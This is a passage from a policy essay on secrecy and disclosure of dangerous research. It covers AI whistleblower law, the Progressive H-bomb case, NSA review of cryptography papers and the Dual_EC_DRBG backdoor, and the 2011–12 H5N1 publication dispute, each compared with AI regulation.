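When a company reports too little, officials may depend on its employees for information. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It also prohibits contracts that prevent these employees from giving such warnings. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and update the employee monthly on any investigation.

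If one of these employees shows in court that the warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result may not qualify. Other California law protects employees generally when they report illegal activity, but a dangerous model may not break any law.

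SB 53 does not list the press among the permitted recipients. It would protect a safety tester who sent a document to the attorney general, but not one who gave the same document to a reporter. Anyone who spoke to Axios about the unreleased models would also have lacked SB 53's protection. The state probably left out the press because a journalist might publish details useful to an attacker. The restriction leaves an employee with few protected options if officials receive a warning and do nothing.

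The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, which could help an employee who believes a company has misled investors about a model's safety.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about AI security flaws, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to the press. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

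## Nuclear weapon design and the Progressive case

In early 1939 a few physicists realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Such a reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. No government had told the physicists to keep their work secret, so they had to decide for themselves whether to publish.

### The physicists' pact

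Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the work from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" but later agreed to hold back a paper. Leading British physicists promised their support.

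Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had announced a similar result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting atom releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

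Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons down so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the measurement but kept it secret when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin also persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones without government involvement.

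### What the silence revealed

Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Igor Golovin, a Soviet insider, recalled that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books.

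Flerov's letter may not have changed Stalin's mind, because Soviet intelligence had already learned more from spies than it could have from the journals. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Stalin restarted nuclear research in September 1942 but made it a high industrial priority only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* recounts.

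Still, Flerov needed only a library and enough expertise to notice which papers were missing. A rival could draw the same conclusion about an AI laboratory that regularly published its models' hacking scores and then stopped.

### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb's existence public, and reporters and colleagues would now question the thousands of people who had worked on it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an official account, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing.

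Smyth explained the basic physics, the project's organisation and the ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb. He left out most of the chemistry and metallurgy, as well as implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Under the project's rules, he could include facts that competent scientists already knew or could deduce, or that a small group could discover within a year in a good college laboratory. Project scientists could then discuss anything in the book but had to keep quiet about the rest.

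The rules made sense for each fact on its own, but the book as a whole showed foreign scientists which approaches had worked. The Soviet team used the book, along with stolen information, to choose among several routes to a bomb.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy into permanent law through a category called Restricted Data. The current definition, which dates from 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has removed from the category.

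Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret even if no official has decided to classify it and it has no connection with the government. Mark and Scher note that it can include the work of academics and private companies. If a retired engineer sketches a workable warhead at home, the sketch is secret as soon as she draws it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". She breaks the law if she shows it to someone when she has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

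Congress loosened the system in 1954 because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry, and companies could not build reactors without some of the secrets. The revised act let the government share Restricted Data with industry and added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data.

### The article and the injunction

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tested the law with an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and pieced the account together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

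On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. Knoll said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily uncover such an important secret, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine refused the rewrite, and the government sued on 8 March.

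Both sides submitted affidavits from experts. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, stated for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design in Morland's article. Theodore Postol's affidavit for the defence drew on an article Bethe had written about the hydrogen bomb. Another expert thought that a reader could derive everything in Morland's article from well-known physical principles. Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive* includes an extract from an affidavit stating that a certain topic appears in every physics student's thermodynamics textbook, but a censor has deleted its name.

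Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not locate in public sources. He thought that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and put them together. Warren accepted that building a hydrogen bomb took large industrial facilities and many talented scientists, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He compared publishing it to revealing troop movements in wartime.

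Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute prohibited publication. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Judge Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against The Progressive, he would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could later correct the error. A wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren was comparing a certain loss of freedom with the worst imaginable result of publication, without considering how likely that result was. His own finding about industrial capacity suggests it was remote. If judges used the same reasoning about AI, the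 government could win almost any case by describing a terrible enough outcome.

### How the secret came out

The injunction made it hard for the magazine to argue its case in public. In a June 1979 interview with MPR (1979), Knoll said he could not discuss the article's contents or even confirm or deny what others had published. By then, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find.

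In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake and quickly withdrew them. The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in June.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the bomb's design in a long letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

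The lawsuit also helped confirm Morland's physics, because the government stated in court that much of the article was accurate enough to be secret. If officials had declined to comment, foreign governments would have had to judge for themselves whether a freelance writer was right. There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that did so would have no reason to admit it.

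### What the courts left undecided

An appeals court heard arguments in September 1979, but the case ended before the court ruled. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. Nobody therefore knows whether the Constitution allows Congress to make information secret when a private person produces it without access to government secrets.

The government had also argued that public facts can become secret again when someone combines them in a revealing way. Higher courts never decided whether this argument was right, or whether the "disparity of risk" justifies censorship. Mark and Scher know of no other case that directly tested born secrecy against the First Amendment, so the provisions remain in force.

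### How much time secrecy buys

From 1964 to 1967 the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It hired three physicists, who worked two at a time. They had new doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to classified information. They chose an implosion bomb because the simpler kind seemed too easy. When they needed a test, they described it on paper, and laboratory staff told them the probable result. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

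The experiment probably understates the difficulty a real country would face. The physicists knew that a bomb could work, got expert answers about their tests and never had to produce plutonium. But the experiment suggests that secrecy about the basic design would not delay a capable team for long.

Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, but these did not lead to a workable design. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Soviet scientists struggled with one of them until early 1954. They then found their own version of the design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had conceived in spring 1951. The American secret therefore lasted about three years against a very well-funded rival.

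A lack of materials could delay a country that already had the design. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. Soviet scientists spent part of that time checking his information. The country also had to find and mine uranium, purify graphite and build a reactor, which began producing plutonium only in 1948. Many people conclude from this history that controlling materials did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping ideas secret.

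Sometimes, though, a single fact mattered a great deal. If Fermi had published his carbon measurement in 1940, German scientists could have corrected their error and pursued a cheaper type of reactor. Weart thinks this might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

### A born-secret rule for AI

Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research, including research by private companies. Congress would have to pass a new law, since no agency has this power now. A draft treaty published on the website If Anyone Builds It would go further. Its *Article VIII*, which cites the Atomic Energy Act, would create categories of controlled and banned AI research, and an international secretariat could move the boundary between them.

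The case for such a rule is that AI ideas may be more useful to outsiders than weapon designs were. A country with Morland's article still had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, but a company that learns a better training method can try it on computers it already owns. For the same reason, the rule would be harder to enforce. Mark and Scher acknowledge that people can share AI research, and even begin development, on personal computers. RAND, a research organisation, notes that a developer can keep a model's weights in one secure place, but the techniques behind them are spread more widely.

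Legislators would also struggle to define what must be kept secret. A bomb design has few other uses, but a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws may also make it better at fixing them. If the law covered test results too, a developer that found its model could break into hospital computers might need official permission to warn the hospitals. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and took eight years to let companies see the secrets they needed.

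The main constitutional objection is the rule against prior restraints, which the government can overcome only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. In 1979 the government could cite the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, so a ban would need hard evidence about the particular research. The government has more evidence of danger from the models of 2026, but proof that a model can break into computers does not show that publishing a particular paper would cause irreparable harm.

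In December 2026 the NSA pursued similar control over one kind of AI research without a new law. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the agency had directed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their work on cryptography, and that its legal authority to do so was unclear. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the three companies had paused work and that the agency might require researchers to hold security clearances and show it their findings first. The Atomic Energy Act would not give the agency this authority, because Restricted Data covers nuclear information, not cryptography.

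## Cryptography research and voluntary review by the NSA

The NSA first tried to restrain private research on cryptography in the late 1970s, when the researchers worked at universities. The resulting dispute led to a scheme in which authors could send the agency their papers before publication. This scheme is the closest precedent for the voluntary review of AI models that President Trump ordered in 2026.

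### Why open research alarmed the agency

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes and kept it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. Banks could use it, but foreign governments could also use it to keep the NSA from reading their messages.

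Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the government's worries that open publication might give foreign governments codes the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, or help them attack American codes. The risk to American codes lasted for decades because the equipment stayed in use that long. In 1982, some machines in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new ones to remain in use until 2030.

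There was also a security argument for openness. American businesses increasingly relied on electronic messages and records, which foreign agents might alter to cause economic chaos. Strong public encryption would help prevent that, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned in a letter that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA, but he gave only his home address. The IEEE went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers to secure their universities' legal backing. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee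 found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent. In spring 1978 the Patent Office told him that he could be imprisoned for two years and fined $10,000 if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

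### How invention secrecy works

Both orders relied on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force and now appears in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If the commissioner of patents thinks publishing a private inventor's application might harm national security, the commissioner shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes publication would be harmful, the commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only believe that publication might be harmful.

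An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. During a war or a declared national emergency, it continues without renewal, and the emergency President Harry Truman declared in 1950 was formally still in effect in early 1978. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who breaks an order may face prosecution and forfeit the patent and any claim to compensation.

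Compensation is hard to get. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that inventors must prove they lost money on an invention they could not show to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the court accepted that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, but the inventor received nothing after the trial because the evidence of his losses was speculative.

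*Invention Secrecy Activity* (Aftergood) lists 6,471 invention secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its publication date, gives 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, private inventors received 76 and the NSA sponsored only two. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government has not released its current criteria for the orders, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern encryption.

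The act applies only to inventions in patent applications. A researcher who publishes a paper without seeking a patent avoids the review, and so does an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret.

### Inman's case for restraint

After the 1978 orders failed, Inman argued his case in public, which NSA directors rarely did. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its own messages. He wanted to restrict only a central core of sensitive work. Three years later, by then at the CIA, he told scientists that if they refused voluntary review, public anger about technology reaching the Soviet Union would lead to laws they would like even less.

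The agency also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded them anyway, but required Adleman to submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

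The best evidence for Inman's argument was secret. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not clearly assess the need for secrecy. The group had not sought security clearances and accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis.

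In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the agency's advice. These rules were public, unlike those of the 2026 framework.

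Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls. Congress never made the review compulsory, but the restrictions the NSA reportedly sought from three AI companies in December 2026 would come close to what Davida feared.

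### Why the scheme faded

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the voluntary scheme. It saw national security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that the parties resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. This suggests that review did not greatly hamper research, but it does not show how much sensitive information the scheme protected, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper.

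The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It worried about missing a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, because other people already had copies by then.

Voluntary review suited cryptography while the field was small. A few dozen people, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. But during the 1980s the field grew and became international, and foreign authors had little reason to consult an American intelligence agency. In early 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an identification method invented by three Israeli researchers, who had already presented their work at conferences. The Patent Office withdrew the order within days.

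A leak two years later showed why the NSA had worried about copies. Xerox had sent the agency a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's outside readers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online, and the government took no action. By then most authors were publishing without asking the NSA.

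Academic opinion had also turned against broad controls. A National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

### Bernstein and the export rules

Export law, which Meyer had cited in 1977, remained an obstacle for much longer. The government classed encryption software as a munition, and posting it online counted as an export because foreigners could download it. These rules stayed in place even though Justice Department lawyers had advised in 1978 that using them against researchers' publications would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

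In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, and applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

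The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the Commerce Department changed the rules in January 2000 to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. A judge dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work. As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave way before a higher court could settle the constitutional question.

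Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with short 40-bit keys, and in 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in under four hours. Foreign companies sold stronger products, so the controls cost American companies sales without preventing other countries from getting strong encryption.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

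The NSA could also influence public cryptography by helping to write technical standards. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard. Critics suspected that the unexplained tables at the centre of the design hid a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets whoever planted it read other people's messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* reported that the agency had not tampered with the design. In the 1990s one of IBM's designers revealed that the tables protected against a powerful attack, which IBM had known about since 1974 and kept secret at the NSA's request.

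According to *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015), advocates of the RSA method made a similar accusation about a digital signature standard that the NSA designed in the early 1990s. So when another NSA design came under suspicion in 2007, some people had reason to think it was another false alarm.

Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys without breaking the encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard in 2006.

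The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *P* and *sP* to *s*. The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator starts with a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. It computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
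2. It computes *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next *s*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recover *sQ*. They then multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives them the next secret number, and with it all later output. Other people can see *P* and *Q* but cannot calculate *d*.

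Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this weakness at a conference in August 2007. The NSA had supplied the points without explaining how it chose them, though Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse it of knowing *d*. The generator was also much slower than its alternatives, so there was little innocent reason to use it, but NIST kept it in the standard. Emails that NIST released years later show that one of its cryptographers had asked about *Q* in 2004. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating the point and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

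In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme costing about $250 million a year and aimed in part at weakening commercial encryption and influencing standards. The *Times* said that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw found in 2007 in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, and had eventually become sole editor of the standard that specified it. The newspapers did not publish those memos. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

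Within days of the first reports, NIST advised people to stop using the Dual_EC_DRBG generator and reopened the standard for comment. NIST dropped the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015, almost eight years after the Microsoft researchers' talk. A panel of outside experts told NIST that it could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it independently and reject it.

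Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA has *d*, but few cryptographers doubt it. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as a fact that the agency inserted a backdoor. The design also helped intruders who altered the software of the network equipment maker Juniper, which discovered the changes in 2015. Outside researchers worked out that Juniper had been using Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and that in 2012 the intruders had replaced this point with another, probably to read customers' encrypted traffic.

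### The unexplained seeds

The NSA also supplied numbers for the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which now help secure much of the web. Each curve depends on a coefficient computed by hashing, or scrambling, an arbitrary number called a seed. The hashing prevents anyone from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to its seed. But if the NSA secretly knew how to break a small fraction of all curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve it could break.

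The seeds came with "no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with them, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. In 2019, NIST told Steve Weis, a security engineer who had requested the records under FOIA, that it had none. Weis published the correspondence in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original wording.

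*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

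In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own implementation of the method and confirmed the result. He also calculated that the NSA would have had only about 2³⁰ options if it could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 as a starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each. That is too few to target a small class of weak curves. A possible attack that Bernstein and his fellow cryptographer Tanja Lange described in 2017 required trying about 2⁷⁰ seeds, roughly a trillion times more.

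The method produces 21 valid seeds in the runs that Valsorda lists, but the standards used only 10 of them, and the difference is still unexplained. He suspects a bug or an extra check that used up some of the random numbers. He allows for 16 curves per starting time to cover this gap, so even deliberate selection would not have given the NSA enough choice.

Most specialists had already trusted the NIST curves. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA could have planted weak curves only if it knew of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that the doubts nevertheless weakened trust in the internet's security over time, and Valsorda says that they damaged confidence in sound systems. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a rival that Bernstein designed.

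In both cases, outsiders had numbers from the NSA but no explanation of where they came from. A truthful explanation of *Q* would presumably have exposed the backdoor. A note in 2000 saying that the curves' seeds came from drand48 and the clock would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, because the seeds were already public. NIST could have insisted on an explanation for both before it published the standards, or chosen numbers that needed none. In 2005, a European group called Brainpool published curves whose seeds came from the digits of π and *e*.

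## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSA tried to see cryptography papers before journals printed them. In late 2011, American health officials also intervened before publication, asking the authors and journals to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. They dropped the request four months later.

The papers concerned H5N1, a flu virus that mainly infects birds. It rarely passes to people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Doctors may have missed mild cases, so the true rate was probably lower. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals. Neither team designed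 its experiments to measure how contagious or deadly the altered viruses were, and the results did not show how likely such a virus was to arise in nature.

### The request to omit the methods

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board, a committee of outside experts founded in 2005, unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

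The health department agreed with the non-binding advice and passed it on, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journals responded cautiously but suggested they might follow the advice, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

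The board's members explained their recommendation in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. They feared that a person, an organisation or a government could use the details to make a similar virus. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also worried that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely. Omitting the methods would have only partly addressed that worry, since other laboratories could still learn from the general conclusions that the experiment could succeed, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms.

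On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. It lasted about a year.

### Geneva and the second vote

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read both papers, in full and in redacted form, under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and that full publication would be better for public health, after a public explanation of the research and a safety review. The participants included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, so the group may have leaned towards publication from the start.

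The American board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. It received revised versions of the papers, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

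The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Based on Fouchier's data, the six dissenters thought that his altered viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse the work. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

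Both papers were clearer by March, which was one reason for the board's second vote. National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) gives another, that the government had no power to make anyone withhold the details. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, had told the board that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. The board also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, but it did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Outsiders therefore could not judge how much the vote reflected new science and how much it reflected the government's lack of power to keep the details secret.

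Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the recommendations on 20 April. The Dutch government, still conducting its own review, maintained that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology under European rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier disagreed but applied for a licence, which he received later that month. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether the manuscript had needed a licence.

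*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, in an issue devoted to H5N1 that was free to read (emptywheel, 2012).

### Why redaction failed

The plan depended on a secure channel for sharing the details, and none existed. Someone had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the details safely and keep hundreds of recipients from passing the information on. The Geneva group thought nobody could solve these problems quickly. In March, three months after officials had said they were working on a channel, the board was still urging the government to build one.

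Much of the information was also already circulating. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, dates widely read press reports to late November, about a week before the board made its first recommendation. Colleagues, reviewers and editors had seen the manuscripts. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so the Geneva group thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed.

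American law also made selective sharing awkward. Since 1985, presidential policy has been that the government should either classify the results of federally funded basic research or leave them unrestricted, unless a statute says otherwise. The executive order on classification also bars the government from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Fouchier's text was already in Rotterdam, where American classification could not easily restrict it.

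If officials had instead kept the omitted details as unclassified records to hand out, the public could have requested them under FOIA. Published research is generally exempt from export controls, but details cut from a published paper may not be, so an American scientist might have needed a licence to send a foreign colleague the paragraphs that *Nature* had left out.

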